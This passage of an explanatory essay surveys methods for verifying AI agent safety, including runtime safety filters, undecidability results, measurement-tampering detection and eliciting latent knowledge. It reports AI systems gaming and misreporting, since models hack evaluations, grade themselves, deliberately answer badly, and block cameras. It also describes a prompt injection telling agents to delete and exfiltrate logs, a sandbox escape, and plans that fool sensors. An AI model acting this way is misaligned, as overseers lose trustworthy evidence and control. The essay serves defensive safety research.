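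The choice of facts determines which situations the abstraction can distinguish. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the list omits the time since it left, the abstract state is the same whether the robot left one minute ago or nine, although only in the second case is it about to break the rule.

The frequencies also reflect the behavior of the agent that produced the recordings, so they may go out of date when someone replaces the model.

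### A certificate for any controller

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid that problem. They place a filter between the agent and its tools, and calculate a limit on the risk that holds for every agent that obeys the filter. There are five steps:

1. *Reduce the transcript.* Engineers choose a few predicates, such as "holds write capability", "inside a protected directory" and "an irreversible call has executed". (The last one is a history variable.) The truth values of these predicates form the abstract state s. The engineers also sort tool calls into a finite number of types, one of which, HALT, hands control to a person.
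2. *List the possible results.* For each abstract state and each type of call, the engineers list every abstract state that could come next. Listing too many is safe, but omitting one breaks the guarantee.
3. *Estimate the probabilities.* The logs of earlier runs show how often each result occurred. The true probabilities may differ, so the method surrounds each estimate with a margin β.
4. *Assume the worst.* A calculation finds the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state within T calls, if the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted call and the true probabilities are the most dangerous ones within the margins.
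5. *Forbid calls until the risk is acceptable.* The filter starts by permitting everything. A program then removes permissions one at a time until the worst-case risk is within a chosen budget.

For step 3, the margin is

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

where n is the number of observations used, k is the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations of state and call with more than one possible result, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the margins is too small.

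Baheri and Wei fix n before anyone looks at the logs and use exactly the first n observations, because the agent that produced the logs chose its calls in response to earlier results. If there are fewer than n observations, the calculation allows any listed result to have any probability.

Step 4 works backwards from the end. Let V₀(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With k calls left, an unsafe state still has the value 1 and a halted one has 0. For any other state,

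Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a, and over probabilities q within the margin, of Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum covers the possible next states s′. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent that obeys the filter has a higher chance than V_T of reaching an unsafe state. This covers agents that act at random, remember the whole transcript or try to cause harm, because the calculation already assumes the most dangerous choice at every step. The hospital could replace its planner without repeating the calculation.

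The margins are wide. Suppose a call has two listed results, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 10,000 uses of it, none of which did harm. If R is 100 and δ is 0.05, β is about 0.041. The worst case can add half of this to the probability of harm, since any probability added to one result must be taken from the other. So the calculation allows a 2 percent chance of harm per call, or about a one-third chance over 20 calls. With a risk budget of 5 percent, the filter would have to either forbid the call or add a count of such calls to its list of facts and allow only two.

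### The experiments

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. A filter built from 12,000 recorded runs had a certified risk of 0.072 and a true worst-case risk of 0.009. They then repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

The second test was closer to the hospital's situation. An agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in that directory, whether it had write capability, whether it had confirmation, and whether it had issued a destructive call. The agent could cause harm in two ways. It could gain write access to the directory before confirmation and then write or delete, or it could delete something elsewhere and then send data out. The logs came from 4,000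 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

The researchers built five filters from these logs and let an adversary loose on each:

| Filter | Certified risk | Adversary's chance of harm | Combinations of state and call forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | no certificate | 0 | 80.2% |
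| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The first filter gave the harmful calls a probability of zero because they never appeared in the logs, so it certified zero risk and failed every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an unseen call as able to produce any of its listed results, and blocks the call if any of those results could lead to harm.

Their certified risk of zero therefore depends more on the engineers' lists of possible results than on the logs. Even with 4,000 observations, the margin allows a chance of about 3 percent per call. If a permitted call could have led directly to harm, the certified risk would have been well above zero.

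Finally, they put seven controllers behind the same filter: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two settings each. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter ended in harm, compared with between 0 and 84.7 percent of episodes without it, depending on the controller.

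The largest model had obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes at one setting. The filter blocked all 39 attempted deletions and left the model's success rate at 55.3 percent. It raised the middle model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. That model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the filter blocked the change, the model went back and asked.

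The 1,050 clean episodes alone show only that the average rate of harm is probably below 0.29 percent. The theorem adds much more because it also covers controllers that nobody tested. The tested models were far weaker than today's best and could only reply with the name of a tool. The theorem already allows for an adversary, so these limits don't weaken it, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a tool effect that the engineers didn't list.

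### The price of an omitted fact

The calculation assumes that, given the listed facts and the chosen call, the rest of the transcript doesn't help predict the next abstract state. Few lists will satisfy this assumption. For example, a deletion may be slightly more likely to go wrong after one transcript than after another, even if the two agree on every listed fact.

Let η be the largest such difference, measured by adding up the differences in the probability of each possible result. Baheri and Wei prove that the guarantee still holds if every margin grows by η, and that this adds at most

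Tη/2

to the certified risk. A difference of η can shift only η/2 of the probability towards harm, and it can do so once per step.

With T = 20 and η = 0.01, the addition is up to 20 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.10. That is twice a risk budget of 0.05, before counting any risk from the rest of the calculation. For the hospital's 40 steps, η must be at most 0.0025 to keep the addition from exceeding 0.05.

Measuring η that finely is very hard. Baheri and Wei test whether the next abstract state still depends on the previous one, once the current state and call are known. In the file-system test, they found no significant dependence in any of the 15 combinations with enough data, and the largest difference was 0.08. But shuffling the data produced differences of up to about 0.20 by chance, so the test could not detect a real difference of 0.01. If the 0.08 difference were real, it would add up to 0.40 over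 the test's ten steps. The method did catch the serious defect they created by removing "has confirmation" from the list, with 4 of 7 combinations failing the test. They conclude that one can use logs to refute a list of predicates but never to certify it.

The bound also has to cover the worst transcript, however unusual. In the example, step 22 silently dropped the allergy notes of 300 patients, and step 29 deleted the only backup that still had them. Suppose the list includes "patient data permanently lost" as an unsafe fact, but not whether the newer copies are complete. Step 29 is certain to do harm after one history and certain not to after another, so the difference is 2, the largest possible, and this single step adds 1 to the bound. The certificate then allows a 100 percent risk, which makes it worthless.

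Some omissions have no effect on the result of this formula, which is more worrying. If no fact on the list concerns allergy notes, losing them does not count as an unsafe state. The listed facts may change in the same way whether or not the notes exist, so η can be 0. The hospital's certificate would then be correct even though 300 patients had no allergy notes.

### Halting and harm as assumptions

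Baheri and Wei describe two of their other assumptions as requiring only that harm can't be undone and that stopping is always possible, but these are the two that are hard for overseers.

Engineers have to mark the unsafe abstract states in advance. In the file-system test this was easy, because "harm" meant certain sequences of tool calls. In the hospital, someone would first have to settle the baseline, the tolerance, the deadline and who must be able to restore what, and then find facts in the transcript that show when a loss has become irreparable. The list can't include a fact that no tool's output reveals.

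The second assumption is that HALT always leads to a safe state from any state that isn't already unsafe. The certificate therefore can't show that overseers can halt the system. The assumption also ensures that a filter exists for every risk budget, even zero, because the filter can forbid everything except HALT. A hospital partway through moving its clinics between two sites doesn't have that option, because stopping there isn't safe.

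The engineers could add "the halting procedure works" to the list and mark its absence as unsafe. The filter would then block a step that disconnects the stop switch. This is a sensible use of the method, but they would still need to define "works" and find a way to determine from the transcript whether the procedure works.

A further assumption is that a call has the same chance of each result whichever model makes it. This is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file for anyone with permission, but less reasonable for emails to hospital staff, because a more persuasive model will get different replies if the type of call is just "send email".

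*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how much enforcement depends on having the necessary predicates. Its running example is an assistant with three rules: keep transfers to any recipient below a daily cap, send nothing after the user revokes access, and never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. A program can check the first two from amounts, dates and a record of the revocation. The third needs the predicate "contains personal data", which only a fallible judge can evaluate.

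Ray proves that if the filter receives correct values for its predicates, it can enforce exactly those rules whose violations show up at a definite point, provided it can determine from the history whether that point has come. With a fallible judge, the filter has to trade missed violations against false alarms. For a single decision, no filter can improve on the best trade-off the available information allows.

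### Invariants of the agent's own software

Facts about an agent's software are easier to list completely, because programmers decide what its states are. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) checks such facts exhaustively for a program that runs AI agents and carries out their tool calls. The most important invariant is that no action takes effect without a token, which the control software issues only after approving that particular action.

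Soni wrote a small model of this mechanism, and a checker found no violation in any of its 291 reachable states. Two further models, of the agent's memory and of its use of tools, have 273 reachable states each. One of the memory invariants is that deleting a record also deletes everything the system derived from it. Checking models this small doesn't require an inductive invariant, because the checker can examine every state.

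Soni also tests the checker on deliberately broken models to make sure that it can detect violations. In one, an action can bypass the approval, and the checker found a violation four steps from the start. Such tests are good practice for any step check, because a checker with a bug may approve everything.

The proof covers the models, which may differ from the code. Soni reduces this risk by replaying recorded runs through the model and rejecting any release whose runs don't fit it. The model excludes the learned component that scores how risky an action looks. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests.

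Even a perfect proof of these invariants would not answer the hospital's main question. If the control software approves step 29, the deletion carries a valid token and every invariant holds, whether or not the other copies are complete. The deletion rule also covers the agent's memory but not a copy that somebody emailed to a contractor last week.

These invariants are still worth having, because every guard on the plan depends on them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that a sandbox contains a program only if every way out passes through its monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment through a package registry that the monitor didn't cover. A checker can examine every route in a model, but someone has to make sure the deployed system has no others.

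### The silent plan

The omissions discussed so far come from not knowing enough about the world. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that some omissions are unavoidable even when the rule is unambiguous and the world never changes.

In the paper, a gatekeeper reads a program's code and decides whether it may run, under the rule that it must never perform some forbidden operation. A *checkable rulebook* is a finite set of rules that comes with finite, machine-checkable evidence for every program it admits. The paper proves that no checkable rulebook admits all the safe programs and only those.

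The proof uses a *silent plan*, a program that runs for ever and never does anything visible:

1. The silent plan never performs the forbidden operation, so it is safe.
2. Take any computation M. Write a program that first runs M invisibly and then, if M finishes, performs the forbidden operation.
3. If M never finishes, this program looks exactly like the silent plan and is safe. If M finishes, it is unsafe.
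4. Evidence that the program is safe would therefore be evidence that M never finishes. It follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no method can supply such evidence for every computation that runs for ever.

The same argument applies to any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others. The silent plan falls on one side of the rule, and no checkable rulebook can describe that side exactly.

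A short program can be very hard to classify. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

Kang and Kim attribute the difficulty to the form of the claim. A single input that leads to a violation after some number of steps proves a program unsafe, but a program is safe only if no input leads to a violation after any number of steps, and no finite list of passed tests can establish that. They also prove that a more capable AI tester doesn't remove the problem. It may find violations sooner, but as long as it finds none, the search looks the same whether there are none or it hasn't reached one yet.

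Kang and Kim stress that individual programs can still be proved safe, because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. An inductive invariant proves safety for a given program, as n ≥ 1 did for every plan made of copies and guarded deletions.

Hard cases also seem to be rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those whose status was known. This is only mildly reassuring for overseers of a clever planner, because the planner's programs aren't random.

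The theorem applies only to programs that can express any computation and have no fixed limit on their running time. A list of 40 simple tool calls isn't such a program, but if step 15 runs a script the planner wrote, the theorem applies to that script.

### Restrictions, false alarms and horizons

One reply is to restrict the plans. If the hospital accepts only steps of a few known kinds, someone can prove once that each kind preserves the invariant. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something similar for AI systems as a whole. They would build them from a finite set of operations that people have already proved aligned, and require every computation to finish after finitely many steps. (This kind of halting is a program reaching its end, not overseers stopping it.)

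Nayebi, who proves that no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave, doubts that people would accept such limits on AI agents. This doubt is plausible for general-purpose agents, but the hospital can restrict the plans it accepts for one migration without restricting what the planner can do elsewhere.

Another reply is to accept false alarms. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it has to admit and none that it has to refuse. The list can leave out other safe programs. Operating systems already work this way when they admit an extension to their core only after a verifier has proved it safe.

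The cruder the list, the more safe models it rejects. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of one simple kind and admitted only those that didn't contain the forbidden operation. This accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Finite models like these can be checked exactly, so a better list could accept every safe one. But for programs in a language that can express any computation, every sound list, meaning one that admits no unsafe program, rejects some safe ones. Given such a list, someone can write a program that searches for a proof that the list admits it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound list can't admit this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the list's checker.

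The third reply is to limit the horizon to the next H steps. For a program without randomness, the gatekeeper can find out what happens in those steps by running the program in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Nayebi extends the idea to agents that behave partly at random, and argues that a verifier can check safety over a limited horizon in randomised polynomial time. The verifier simulates the agent many times and estimates how often it misbehaves. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of misbehaving within the horizon, but the test in the proof returns "SAFE" whenever the estimated rate is below one in four. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass.

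Overseers could set a stricter threshold, but they would need many more runs. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, they need 299 runs without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 they need about 30,000. They would also need a simulator that resembles the hospital closely enough for the results to apply there.

A check that simulates a plan up to a fixed time horizon does not cover what happens afterward. If step 26 tells a contractor to shred the old disks on Friday and the simulation ends on Wednesday, the disks are still intact at the end of every run. The check can catch the shredding only if its list of unsafe facts includes a shredding order that can no longer be cancelled.

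## Evidence that the plan itself can alter

Adding the shredding order to the list of unsafe facts helps only if some reading shows whether anyone can still cancel the order, and the plan may be able to change that reading. When a disk fails silently, the backup list is wrong by accident, and the hospital can estimate how often that happens. But suppose a step in the plan creates an empty file that the backup software marks as a good copy. This raises c, the number of listed copies, by one without changing n, the number of intact copies. An ordinary plan would include such a step only by mistake, but a planner that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the guard may choose the step because it raises c.

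### Selecting for plans that pass

The argument that a check may fail against a strong planner has three premises:

1. Some plans make the reading true without making the fact true.
2. The planner searches for plans that pass the check.
3. Plans that change only the reading may score higher than honest ones, because they skip costly work. Copying the records takes hours, and creating an empty file takes a second.

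If all three hold, the plan that the planner picks may be much more likely to be unsafe than a typical plan that passes.

None of the premises requires the planner to want to deceive anyone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a sensor fault inflated a simulated robot's reward when the robot hit the ground hard at speed. A standard learning algorithm trained with the fault performed worse, by the uncorrupted measure, than one trained without it.

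NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view of AI models that cheat on evaluations. It judges a test's validity by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

### Ten thousand plans

Suppose the planner generates 10,000 candidate plans, of which 100 are unsafe. The check passes every safe plan and misses 2 percent of the unsafe ones, so 9,900 safe plans and 2 unsafe plans pass. If the hospital picks one of these at random, the chance that it is unsafe is 2/9,902, or about 0.02 percent.

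Now suppose the two unsafe plans also score highest, and the hospital runs the highest-scoring plan that passes. The hospital then always runs an unsafe plan. Halving the miss rate doesn't help, because one unsafe plan still passes and still outscores the safe ones.

The risk depends on how much the planner searches. If it considers only a random sample of the 10,000 plans, the figures are:

| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
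|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The check is the same in every row. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence about the plan that a thorough search will select.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for this effect. If a system picks at random among the answers that pass a check, the chance that its choice is correct equals the share of passing answers that are correct. If it picks the one with the highest score, that chance comes to depend, as the number of candidates grows, on the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. In the hospital's case, the first share is 99.98 percent and the second is zero.

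The second figure can also be the higher one, so the conclusion depends on the third premise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results on when selecting by an imperfect measure stops working. More selection keeps helping if extreme scores come mostly from very good plans, but it becomes useless and then harmful if they come mostly from large errors in the measure. A hospital is at less risk if its honest plans differ widely in quality and cheating saves only a few minutes than if its honest plans all take about six hours and a cheating plan takes one hour.

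The miss rate may not stay at 2 percent either. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that tests accept more of a model's incorrect answers as the model becomes more capable. For checks that give a score, this happened because of where the pass mark was set. Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

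Even a random choice is dangerous when safe plans are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 plans are safe, about 200 unsafe ones pass the same check, and a random pick among the 210 is unsafe 95 percent of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for hard problems, showing that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Searching longer doesn't solve this, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already pointed out, because the check can't distinguish wrong answers that pass from right ones. The hospital should therefore record how many plans the check rejected before one passed, and be suspicious if the number is large.

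### How often current models do this

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks each and asked them to reach a pass mark, without telling them either to cheat or not to. The paper reports 105 cases in which a model exploited the evaluation instead of solving the task, and every model did so on at least three tasks.

The type of task mattered much more than the model. The cheating rate was 30.5 percent on tasks that covered a research pipeline and 2.9 percent on more specific ones. On one task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. The researchers traced when the cheating began in 57 runs, and in 27 it followed something the model had seen, such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule.

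For the hospital, this suggests looking first at the steps where the plan produces its own evidence. If the planner writes both the copying script and the restore test, a passed test is much weaker evidence.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model that can plan around a sensor must in some sense represent what the sensor will miss, so the overseers could try asking the model about the world instead of relying on the sensor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting the model to answer honestly.

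In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for action sequences that lead to footage they would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

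If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model has to account for the swap to predict that the camera will still show a diamond. People could avoid such plans if they could ask the model "Is the diamond still in the room?" and trust the answer. So Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions using the same internal computation as the predictions. The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple situations where people are sure of the right answer, in the hope that it will still answer honestly in harder ones.

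But at least two reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* reports what the model has inferred about the world. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the footage.

| Situation | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief carries it off on camera | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
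| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The honest reporter and the human simulator differ only in the last row, and people can't label that row reliably because the footage would fool them too. Training on human judgements therefore doesn't favour the honest reporter. If people mislabel some training examples, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

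Christiano and colleagues tried to find better training examples. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the footage truthfully. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the model may still know some that nobody has learned. Each improvement lets people label more situations correctly, but a more sophisticated human simulator would still pass.

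Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into two theorems about an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the most reward in all circumstances simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that doesn't discriminate between equally capable AIs *may* produce one that simulates the evaluator.

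The paper assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning. Both assumptions probably make the problem easier than it is in practice. The theorems are also narrower than the title suggests. They show that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would produce an honest reporter anyway. They also don't rule out methods that look inside the model for a reason to prefer one reporter. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one such method, which aims to distinguish predictions where the diamond really stays from predictions where someone tampers with the cameras.

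### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presented the first experimental version of the problem. It introduced four datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether an event happened. The measurements are always correct in a *trusted* set, while an *untrusted* set includes *fake positives*, cases where every measurement is positive even though the event did not happen. A detector must distinguish these from *real positives* without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set.

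One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. The three measurements are the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock remains, and other code has overwritten the shine measurement and the description.

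The most successful method used failed tampering attempts, which changed only some of the measurements. If the hardness measurement is positive but the shine measurement is negative, something odd has probably happened. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed.

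Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random real positive as more genuine than a random fake one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. This method scored 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on stories about an AI with a profit target, in some of which the AI forged the accounts. It did less well on a dataset about properties of texts. On the fourth dataset, about whether computer programs are correct, no method got much closer than simple baselines did to the score of a detector trained on the true answers.

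*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the vault and story tests with small language models and eight random seeds. The same method scored 0.985 and 0.961, though the paper warns against comparing these figures directly with the earlier ones. The paper's own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted cases and disagree confidently on some of the untrusted ones. One classifier should track the truth and the other the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the vault programs but did worse on the stories.

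ACE doesn't use the measurements from the untrusted set, so it doesn't need failed attempts at tampering to learn from. This advantage matters for planners because one good enough to fool every sensor at once would produce no failed attempts.

These scores are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as the 2 percent miss rate. The researchers wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, and no planner searched for cases the detector would miss. A detector that ranks 98.5 percent of random pairs correctly may still fail on the plan that a search selects.

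Work in 2026 has moved towards harder tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to answer badly on purpose when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer. A good test model also has to resist attempts to extract the answer and still know more than the overseer. The paper's strongest model resisted much better than earlier ones while keeping the other two properties. As a remedy, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it in use for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Since no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, the model could instead learn to satisfy the best evaluator it has seen.

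### Sensors that the plan can't reach

The most direct remedy is to make the first premise false by using sensors that no permitted step can affect. The hospital can run its restore tests on a machine that the planner has no password for, using a script that the storage team wrote.

Passwords alone aren't enough, because a plan can change the records that the sensor compares against. Step 22 did this when it dropped the allergy notes from the live records, so the comparison must use records that the plan can't alter.

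Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Extra sensors also help much less if the plan can alter several at once. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested methods for detecting falsified readings from sensors that count pedestrians. When the false readings were consistent with each other, every method based only on statistical anomalies did much worse. All the methods did worse still when the attacker designed the readings to evade the specific detector in use.

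*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) shows what several sensors can and can't establish. A landowner who earns carbon credits may dry the soil to distort measurements of its carbon content θ. Suppose drying it by an amount s raises one sensor's reading by s and another's by 3s. If the readings are 22 and 26, then, ignoring noise,

θ + s = 22 and θ + 3s = 26

so s = 2 and θ = 20. The two sensors reveal both the manipulation and the truth, because people know how drying affects each of them. But if the owner can alter each report separately by any amount, there are two equations and three unknowns, and θ could be anything. Adding a third sensor adds a third equation and a fourth unknown.

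The overseers can also test a sensor with cases whose answer they know. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) inserts known signals into a data channel and uses what arrives to estimate how often someone is changing them. The hospital could place damaged copies among the good ones and see whether the test rejects them. This works only if the plan can't distinguish the planted copies from the rest.

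For some invariants, there may be no sensors that the plan can't affect. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. That seems too pessimistic for backup copies, which a technician can test by restoring them on a separate machine. It is more convincing for "no patient has suffered lasting harm", because much of the evidence comes from staff and records that the plan affects.

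### An invariant about the sensors

If a plan could affect a sensor, the overseers can add a second predicate, u, which is true when nothing has disturbed the restore test, the records it compares against or its log. The guard on step 29 becomes c ≥ 2 ∧ u, and the domain assumption weakens from "c ≤ n" to "if u, then c ≤ n". Each step must then also preserve u. The checker can test this if every step comes with a full list of what it changes.

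This is an improvement because the step check now covers the plan's effect on the evidence. However, u is also a fact about the world that the overseers only partly observe. They might compare the test script with a stored fingerprint, but the plan might be able to change the fingerprint too. A sound guard has to refuse any reading that permitted steps could have faked, so the chain of checks must end at something that no permitted step can change, such as a disk that another team keeps offline.

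"Disturbed" is also hard to define. The robot hand never touched the camera, so "the camera is undamaged and connected" was true throughout. The predicate for "disturbed" has to cover everything between the fact and the sensor's reading of it, including the empty space in front of the lens.

### Planners that gain nothing by passing

Another option is to address the second premise by not rewarding the planner for what the sensors show. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Agents that plan many steps ahead learn to block the camera with one box first, which lets them push both boxes in and earn 2 points.

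Under MONA, the agent chooses each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens. The agent gains nothing by blocking the camera, because the extra point comes later and doesn't count towards the choice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast with ordinary training from the original data. Agents with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

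Real overseers aren't perfect, so Heath also tried one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do either.

MONA has other limits. In a loan application experiment, the agent went back to cheating when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on simulated outcomes. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and it doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as creating an empty file that counts as a backup, which the overseer would still have to recognise.

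Changing the planner's reward doesn't stop the hospital from selecting among plans, either. In the 10,000-plan example, the hospital caused the problem by running the highest-scoring plan that passed the check, and this could happen even if the planner was never trained on the check. Sending rejected plans back until one passed would cause a similar problem.

A simple precaution is to choose at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring plans that pass. If the two unsafe plans are among them, the risk of choosing an unsafe plan falls from 100 percent to 0.2 percent, and the hospital still gets a plan from roughly the best tenth. Farquhar and colleagues mention quantilization, a method based on a similar idea that Taylor proposed in 2015. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give a more general reason to limit optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They prove that, under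 certain conditions, a very capable AI pursuing a fixed and imperfect goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

Random choice protects the hospital only if most of the plans that pass are safe. So the hospital could also limit how many plans the planner may submit, and have a person find out why the first few failed before running the check on any more.

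## Sufficiency: whether a short list of constraints could ensure safety

Suppose each predicate on the overseers' list has a precise meaning and sensors that the plan can't alter, and the guard blocks any step that would make one false. The plan may still do damage of a kind that the list doesn't mention. The hospital can tolerate a few such gaps because a migration of patient records can do only limited damage. But it isn't obvious that any list short enough to read would contain an AI system capable of threatening everyone's survival.

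### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, conjectured in 2022 that a short list of constraints could ensure safety. He called this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means "concerned with duties and prohibitions").

The hypothesis is about finite trajectories in a world model, which are finite sequences of the states the model describes. A feature f gives each trajectory τ a score f(τ) ≤ 0, where 0 is perfect. The hypothesis claims that there is a set of features with three properties:

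- *Understandable*: people can understand the features.
- *Sufficient*: we can be reasonably confident that if every feature is near 0, humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe.
- *Achievable*: technologies within the reach of known science can, with high probability, keep every feature at 0.

The hypothesis is interesting only because the same features must have all three of these properties. Features with two are easy to find. A feature that is always 0 is understandable and achievable, but it does not ensure safety. A feature that is 0 if humanity survives and −1 otherwise is understandable and sufficient, but nobody knows how to keep it at 0, which was the original problem. A neural network trained to score danger might be sufficient and achievable, but nobody could understand it.

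With a history variable that records each feature's score so far, "every score is still above −ε" becomes a predicate of the present state, so it can serve as an invariant. The ceiling at 0 also has a purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because a planner that has reached 0 gains nothing by pushing further. (It may still be searching hard for something else, such as a faster plan.)

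Dalrymple draws an analogy with hearing, in which someone who understands nothing about music can still protect an audience's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The analogy is helpful, but it makes the case for a short list of constraints look stronger than it is, because loud noise damages hearing in a well-understood way and nobody has a complete list of the ways an advanced AI could end civilisation.

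The hypothesis doesn't require the features to capture everything people value. Dalrymple hoped only that they would keep people safe until somebody found a better solution. The hypothesis also allows the features to rule out many harmless plans. The theorems about finite rulebooks show only that a sound list must reject some safe programs, so they don't refute the hypothesis.

### Boundaries

Dalrymple hoped to build most of the features from *boundaries*, an idea that Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant were working to formalise. Roughly, the idea is that an AI must not break into the causal interior of a person or an institution.

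The mathematical tool is the *Markov blanket*. Divide the world into an inside I, an outside E and a boundary B between them. B screens off the inside if

P(I′ | I, B, E) = P(I′ | I, B)

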